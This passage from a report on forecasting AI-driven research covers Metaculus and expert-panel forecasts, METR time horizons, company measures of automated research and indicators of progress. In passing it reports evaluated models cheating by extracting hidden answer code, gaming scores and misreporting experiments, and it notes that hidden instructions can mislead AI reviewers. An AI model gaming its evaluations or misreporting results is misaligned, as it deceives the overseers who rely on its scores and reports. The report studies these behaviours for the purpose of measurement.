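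Under such a rule, a paper that AI produced from start to finish doesn't count if only people's names appear on it. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite the ACL 2025 paper by Intology's system Zochi under the names of two people, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel, so it would have failed the test even if ACL had been one of the three conferences.

A ban on AI authors can therefore pull the forecast well below the chance that a conference accepts a wholly AI-generated paper. Suppose someone is 90% sure that one of the conferences will accept such a paper before 2028, but sees only a 70% chance that it would name an AI as an author. That person should answer 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Requiring a named AI author can also count a paper that isn't wholly AI-generated, because people could add an AI's name to a paper they mostly wrote themselves.

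Two other Metaculus questions are about journals. *When will an AI-written paper first get published* covers the top 50 scientific journals in the Scimago ranking, and *When will a computer program be listed as an author* covers the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal.

| Event | Median in January 2025 | Median in June 2026 | Forecasters in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | June 2029 | November 2027 | 23 |
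| Computer program as an author in the *Annals* | May 2030 | December 2028 | 32 |

Over 17 months, both forecast dates moved earlier by more than a year. The expected wait for the top-50 paper fell from about four and a half years to under a year and a half. But the forecasts remain very uncertain. The range for the top-50 paper runs from August 2026 to May 2030.

The *Annals* forecast depends partly on the journal's authorship policy. If the *Annals* refuses to list programs as authors, as many journals do, it could publish a proof that AI found alone and the forecast event would still not have happened. The top-50 forecast depends on what "AI-written" means. If AI only needs to have written some of the text, such papers have almost certainly appeared already, since most biomedical papers now contain AI text. If AI must also have done the research, the first such paper could be years away.

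Questions with so few forecasters can also go out of date. In June 2026, Metaculus still showed September 2025 as the estimated date when the online forum LessWrong would first select an AI-written post for its front page. Either this had happened and nobody had closed the question, or the 14 forecasters had stopped updating their forecasts. All the June figures predate the autumn's results in mathematics.

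### Papers that use AI as a tool

The main forecast of AI's spread through science comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The panel has 339 experts, of whom 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

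The experts predict that 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, up from 3% in 2022, while the public predicts 20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). A paper is AI-engaged if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords. This definition comes from *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024), which examined about 80 million papers in 20 fields. If nobody has published a new version of that study by the end of January 2031, the institute will repeat it or pay someone else to do so. The keyword list is not public, so outsiders can't yet calculate the same measure.

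Going from 3% to 30% in eight years takes growth of about 33% a year. Duede and colleagues found that AI-engaged papers increased about thirteenfold from 1985 to 2022, or about 7% a year, so the experts expect a sharp acceleration.

More recent figures make their forecast look plausible. The Stanford AI Index figures given earlier put the share at 6% to 9% in 2025, with the number of papers growing by 26% a year. If the share grew at that rate, it would reach 19% to 29% in 2030, close to the range between the public's forecast and the experts'. The share is probably growing a little more slowly, because the total number of papers is rising too, and the two counts use different definitions.

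This forecast has little bearing on when AI will carry out whole projects, because a physics paper that agents produced from start to finish would not count if its abstract didn't mention AI.

### Research without people

OpenAI's March 2028 date is a company target, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast by someone with no stake in the outcome. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. But it defined the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, so the intern did not have to choose its own questions.

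A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the magazine Exame. A rough calculation shows where such a date can come from. In early 2026, the leading model could complete about half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. If that task length doubles every four months, it will reach 1,536 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, in the 28 months to mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach 192 hours, or just over a month of work. The calculation assumes that a trend measured on tasks with automatic tests will also hold for research that has no such tests.

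Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in *Automating AI Research*. He sees a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so a company might still keep people involved. He expects a demonstration within a year or two, using a smaller model because the most advanced ones are expensive and take many people to build.

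His evidence is mostly about engineering. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training code for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times. In another test, agents had to improve small language models by training them further. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people.

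Clark then argues that AI research is itself mostly engineering. Researchers scale up a working system, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again, and only occasionally does someone have an idea that changes the field. AI could therefore keep improving itself without being very creative, though more slowly than if it also had new ideas. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, and he finds it a weakly discouraging sign that no AI insight has clearly surpassed AlphaGo's 37th move in the ten years since. He wrote this in spring 2026, before Claude's results on the zeta function.

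The tests he cites are scored automatically, so they are strong evidence about engineering but don't show whether AI can decide what to build next.

### Why other forecasters expect slower progress

In an April and May 2026 survey, LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' uncertainty is wide, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these figures.

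Some of the experts' reasons concern the world around the AI. Murphy and colleagues quote one expert who thinks that major systems take longer than four or five years to change, and that better AI will keep meeting unexpected barriers. Another expects bottlenecks to matter more as other work speeds up, which is the same argument as Amdahl's law.

The median expert expects AI-discovered drugs to bring in 25% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. A quarter expect 10% or less, and another quarter expect 50% or more. Before they answered, the institute told them that successful drugs had taken 10.5 years on average to get from first clinical trial to approval. At that pace, a drug that enters trials at the end of 2026 would be approved in 2037, however quickly AI had found it.

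Other reasons concern the AI itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that leading agents scored below 20% on tasks that require replicating a whole paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which several leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. If agents can't learn from 30 rounds of a game, it is reasonable to doubt that they will soon learn from years of research as a scientist does. However, the experiment tests only what agents learn from their own notes, and developers could instead train a model on the game directly.

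#### A forecast that is easy to misread

LEAP also described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. In the slow one, AI helps with literature reviews and data analysis but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

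But the experts were forecasting what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert could be certain that most of the panel would choose the middle scenario and still expect 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to an update in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum discussion. Because the 23% is a forecast of future opinion, it can't be compared directly with Clark's 60%.

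### Which disagreements come from definitions

Clark's forecast of 2028 and the panel's of 2050 are closer than they look, because the panel's definition of AGI is very demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An AI that could build its own successor might still fail this test by falling short in an unrelated occupation, such as law.

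Even so, someone who accepts both dates has to explain why an AI that can improve itself would need another 22 years to learn law. The obstacle could be that each improvement would need more computing power, or that AI would lack the data to learn some professions.

Two forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems also differ in their definitions. LEAP's version counts a solution by people if AI substantially assisted them. Metaculus's stricter version, which had a median forecast of March 2034 in January 2025, required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis could satisfy LEAP's definition but not Metaculus's, because an expert steered the work.

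Forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The best model at the time managed 1.5-hour tasks. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, or September 2027. The experts' date implies that each doubling will take about 21 months, so they either expect a sharp slowdown or distrust the trend.

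The deepest disagreement about obstacles is over how much AI research depends on judgment. Clark thinks that most of it is engineering and that AI has nearly mastered engineering. The shadow evaluations suggest that judgment is a separate obstacle, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open questions of this kind. They also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted its results.

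### Forecasts that were too slow

AI has progressed faster than the median LEAP expert predicted on several questions that bear on research.

| Question | Experts' median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
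| Best score on the easier three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 98% on the hardest tier by September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030 | 20% chance | Proofs for two problems in 2026, formal decision pending |

The experts' forecast for the programming result was less wrong than it looks, because the score is based on only 15 problems. Their shorter-term forecast was that AI would solve about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. That score, 33%, was also their forecast for the end of 2030. They answered in November and December 2025, so GPT-5.2 reached in a few months what they had expected to take five years. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, earlier models had already solved three of the problems between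 them, though none had solved more than one. The best score on such a small set can also rise through luck.

The time horizon is better evidence. METR published the 3.1-hour result, from a test of one of Anthropic's models, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left.

The forecast for the Millennium problems can't be scored until the Clay Institute reports a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably couldn't have been made without AI. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a solution alone wouldn't show that the experts' 20% forecast was wrong. But if they had spread that 20% evenly over the period to the end of 2030, they would have given a solution by the end of 2026 only about a 5% chance.

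In earlier research, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

This record probably makes the experts look more pessimistic than they are. A forecast for 2030 can prove too slow as early as 2026, but it can't prove too fast until 2031. The forecasts that AI has already overtaken are also mostly about problems whose answers people can check. Nobody can yet score the panel's predictions for drug sales or AI-engaged papers.

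### Forecasts that were too fast

In December 2024, Elon Musk said AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. By any ordinary reading that did not happen, since agents in mid-2026 still failed at research questions that human teams had answered. One LEAP expert cited a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would do 90% of coding in the United States within six months, and called it "a fantastic dud". In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast has about a year left.

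Both kinds of error may arise because AI's abilities are very uneven. A benchmark forecast covers one narrow skill and counts only the best model, so forecasters can easily underestimate the result. Musk and Amodei made predictions about nearly everything people do. Those predictions depend on the skills that AI learns last, and it is easy to overestimate how soon it will learn them.

### A survey before an experiment

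A survey accompanying the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues shows the same unevenness on a small scale. Before seeing any results, 12 of the team's collaborators predicted how the agents would do. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions.

| Prediction | Respondents who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 | Yes |
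| They get stuck in errors they can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| They select analyses or results to get the outcome they want | 7 of 11 | No significant cases |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers broke the page limit |
| They misreport an experiment | 4 of 11 | Subagents did, but the main agents caught it |

The respondents were too pessimistic about the engineering and the agents' honesty. They were mostly right about judgment, and seven of the 12 had named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of a failure.

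Their median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak recommendation to accept. The original authors rejected both papers, but two results are too few to tell whether 30% was a good forecast. If each paper independently had a 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time. The forecasters evaluate AI for a living and the experiment was about to start, yet their individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

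They were just as unsure about what kind of obstacle the agents would face. Three said a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure with the models of the time, one said it could not, and eight said maybe.

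## How can progress be tracked?

No current measure shows how many AI-produced results hold up when experts check them, or how much human work each one takes. The best-known measure, METR's time horizon, shows that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, but mostly tasks that a program can score. AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but nobody outside the companies has checked them. If a study reports its number of attempts, human hours and spending, readers can calculate more useful numbers, such as human hours per result.

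### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator of AI-produced research has four properties:

1. It counts results that survive checking. Agents could write ten times as many manuscripts without producing any more correct, new and useful results.
2. It records human input. Otherwise a proof that an expert steered for six weeks looks the same as one that came from a one-line request.
3. Researchers repeat it on new models.
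4. It is hard to game, both for models that look for shortcuts and for companies that choose which results to publish.

| Measure | Counts surviving results? | Records human input? | Repeated on new models? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | No | Rarely | Not tied to a model | No |
| Announced proofs | Yes, once experts or Lean confirm them | Sometimes | No | Partly, as companies choose what to announce |
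| Benchmarks with automatic scores | Only what a program can check | Usually | Often | Partly |
| METR's time horizon | Only what a program can check | Yes, agents work alone | Yes | Partly |
| Shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Once, on one question | Yes, as the questions are unpublished |
| AI companies' own measures | No | Partly | Yes | No |

The shadow evaluations come closest to this standard, but they covered only two questions and took up scarce experts' time. *MLReplicate* is unusual in recording cost, running time and how much people intervened. However, people reviewed only the ten papers that an automated reviewer had accepted.

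### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the estimate takes three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. For some tasks, METR has to rely on estimates.
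2. An agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR also checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 67% chance on a two-hour task and a 33% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only one hour.

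A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people with little background knowledge of the task, so METR compares these people to new hires rather than to someone who knows the project well. Near its horizon, a model succeeds about half the time overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

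#### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The original tasks took people at most 16 hours, so estimating a longer horizon means extending the curve beyond nearly all the data.

Suppose a model completes 90% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 52 hours. If the model completes 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, which is one fewer success in a set of ten, the horizon falls to about 25 hours.

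Cheating can also distort the estimate. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

#### The November update

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

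The results on judgment are much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is close to real AI research, so the first useful design from a model would be an informative sign of progress.

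The horizon for software is a poor guide to the horizon in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, such as driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### What AI companies measure

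Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which don't measure whether the work produced correct or useful results.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

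OpenAI bases its "research intern" claim on a different measure, success at well-defined tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That share is useful, but it counts a one-word answer the same as an hour of repairs, so the number of hours people spent helping would be more informative.

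Nobody outside the companies has verified the 26% or the intern claim, but METR has investigated a related question with access to Anthropic's internal information. Mowshowitz summarises its November report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is better evidence than a company's own rating, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't judge how long the acceleration might last.

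Other data suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. These data also come from the companies, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But Naam is right that benchmarks favour tidy tasks.

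### Three measures that a reader can calculate

The survival rate, used earlier for the Erdős problems, is one of three measures that need only a few numbers from a study:

survival rate = surviving results / claimed results

human hours per surviving result = all human hours / surviving results

cost per surviving result = all spending / surviving results

The hours should include time spent writing instructions, correcting the agents, choosing among their outputs, and checking claims that turn out to be wrong. The spending should include failed attempts.

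#### A worked example

If every attempt cost the same, dividing ScientistTwo's average cost per problem by its success rate gives the cost per improvement:

$3,765 / (86/107) ≈ $4,700

This is not yet the cost of a valid paper. Nam and colleagues calculated the average from 33 NeurIPS problems, the same number that the system solved out of 38, so the average may leave out the failures. A failed attempt could cost less, because the system writes no paper, or more, because it uses up every round of refining ideas.

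A higher score also doesn't mean the paper is correct. In 11 of the 49 papers that Nam and colleagues audited, the written method did not match the code until another agent repaired the text. The system also gamed the score on another problem, and a filter had to remove that solution. If experts confirmed only half of the 86 improvements as correct, new and useful, the cost per surviving result would double to about $9,400. None of these figures includes the time people spend checking.

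#### Why checking matters more than generation

If checking one claim takes c hours and a share s of claims survives, each surviving result takes c/s hours of checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that checking takes three working days per item. Each surviving result would then take six working days of checking if half of the items survive, and 46 if 6.5% survive, as in the Erdős screening.

At an illustrative $50 an hour, three eight-hour days of checking would cost $1,200 per item, while computing came to roughly $330 per potential paper. Cheaper models would therefore save much less money than a higher survival rate or faster checking.

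*Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reports an extremely low cost for its bioinformatics system, $0.309 per generated paper. If one paper in a hundred survived checking, the computing cost would be only $31 per surviving paper. But if checking took three hours per paper, people would spend 300 hours for each one that survived.

AI can reduce the checking time too. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers with and without an AI tool that extracts a paper's claims and tests some of them by running code. They found an average of 9.4 issues per paper in 24.8 minutes with the tool, compared with 5.6 issues in 95.6 minutes without it. If 10% of results survive checking, the tool would cut the time per surviving result from about 16 hours to about four. But besides finding faults, reviewers also have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters.

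### Newman's indicators

Around the start of 2025, Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow and a fast path to AGI and listed signs that the public could use to tell them apart. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

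The table covers the signs most relevant to research, and its verdicts are judgments. The spending figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

| Newman's sign | Reached? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very difficult benchmarks | Yes | 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| Long tasks that users find worth the wait and cost | Yes | The 88-hour Navier–Stokes run |
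| Rapid growth in spending on data centres | Yes | Four companies' planned spending for 2026 is up 77% |
| Agents that follow and adapt a plan for hours | Mostly | Good on tasks with tests, but agents still skip planned experiments |
| Work with information that the AI has to find | Mostly | The Purdue agents built their own collections of papers |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Partly | Newer models misreport less, but hidden instructions can still mislead AI reviewers |
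| Success on tasks without clear right answers | Not yet | METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
| New techniques for continuous learning | Not clearly | Agents still rely mainly on notes |

Most of the signs that AI has reached involve money or tasks that a program can check. The signs it hasn't reached resemble the open obstacles in research, especially judgment and lasting learning. By Newman's test, progress is much faster than in his slow scenario, in which tasks that take people more than a few hours prove especially difficult. But it is slower than in his fast scenario, in which he expected AI to have reached nearly all the signs by now.

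He considered AI's effect on AI research the most important sign, though he doubted that outsiders would see it. In his slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the search for breakthroughs. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about twofold, but it measures the growth of capabilities. A twofold speedup therefore can't show which path AI is on, and whether the speedup keeps increasing matters more.

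### Signals to watch in each field

A signal is most useful if people with different expectations agree in advance that it would change their minds. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such signals in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

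The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, while the experts' barely changed. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. The sample is very small, but the results support giving more weight to long, open-ended projects than to another high score on short tasks.

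| Field | Signal | Source | How often to look | Obstacle it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | Horizon on longer tasks, and any useful AI-designed evaluation | Kinniment and colleagues and later METR updates | Every three months | Long runs, judgment |
| Mathematics | Share of a fixed list of open problems solved | Epoch AI's FrontierMath | With each leading model | Finding an approach without a known answer |
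| Mathematics | Other mathematicians reuse a concept from an AI proof | Later papers and Lean's library | Yearly | Forming new concepts |
| Machine learning | Experts accept an agent's answer to their unpublished question | Repeats of the test by Kirgis and colleagues | Every six months | Judging evidence |
| Machine learning | Acceptance rate of wholly AI-generated papers in a main track | Decisions and AI-use statements from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | After each conference | Whole projects, selection |
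| Computational physics | Papers fully reproduced without the original code | *PRBench* | With each leading model | Correct code, noticing wrong results |
| Public health data | Share of reported links that hold in new data | Replications using later NHANES releases | With each release | False findings |
| Wet-lab biology | An independent laboratory confirms an AI-proposed result | Replication papers | Yearly | Physical experiments |
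| Archival history | Share of a collection that machines can search | Archives' annual reports | Yearly | Access to sources |
| Clinical research | Time from first trial to approval for AI-discovered drugs | Trial registers and regulators | Yearly | Hard limits on time |

Each signal should include the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. The Metaculus questions about AI authors are worth checking twice a year, but their outcomes also depend on journals' authorship rules.

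### Signals that should slow a forecast

A forecast should move later if the time horizon grows more slowly. If the horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026, it would reach about 400 hours a year later with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but about 130 hours with a doubling time of seven months. A result near 130 hours on the same tasks would suggest that the recent acceleration had ended.

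The forecast should also move later if AI keeps improving on scored tasks but not on tasks judged by experts. If experts still reject agents' answers to unpublished questions after two more generations of models, even with better scaffolds, judgment would be more likely to need a new method than it seems now. A widening gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work at AI companies, like the one Naam reports, would also be evidence of this.

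In fields without automatic checks, the clearest warning would be if the human hours spent on each surviving result stopped falling. Agents might then write more papers each year while experts confirmed about the same number.

Slow adoption is weaker evidence. Newman points out that inertia and regulation can delay the use of AI without slowing its development. Similarly, arXiv's limit on submissions could hold down preprint counts without slowing AI's development.
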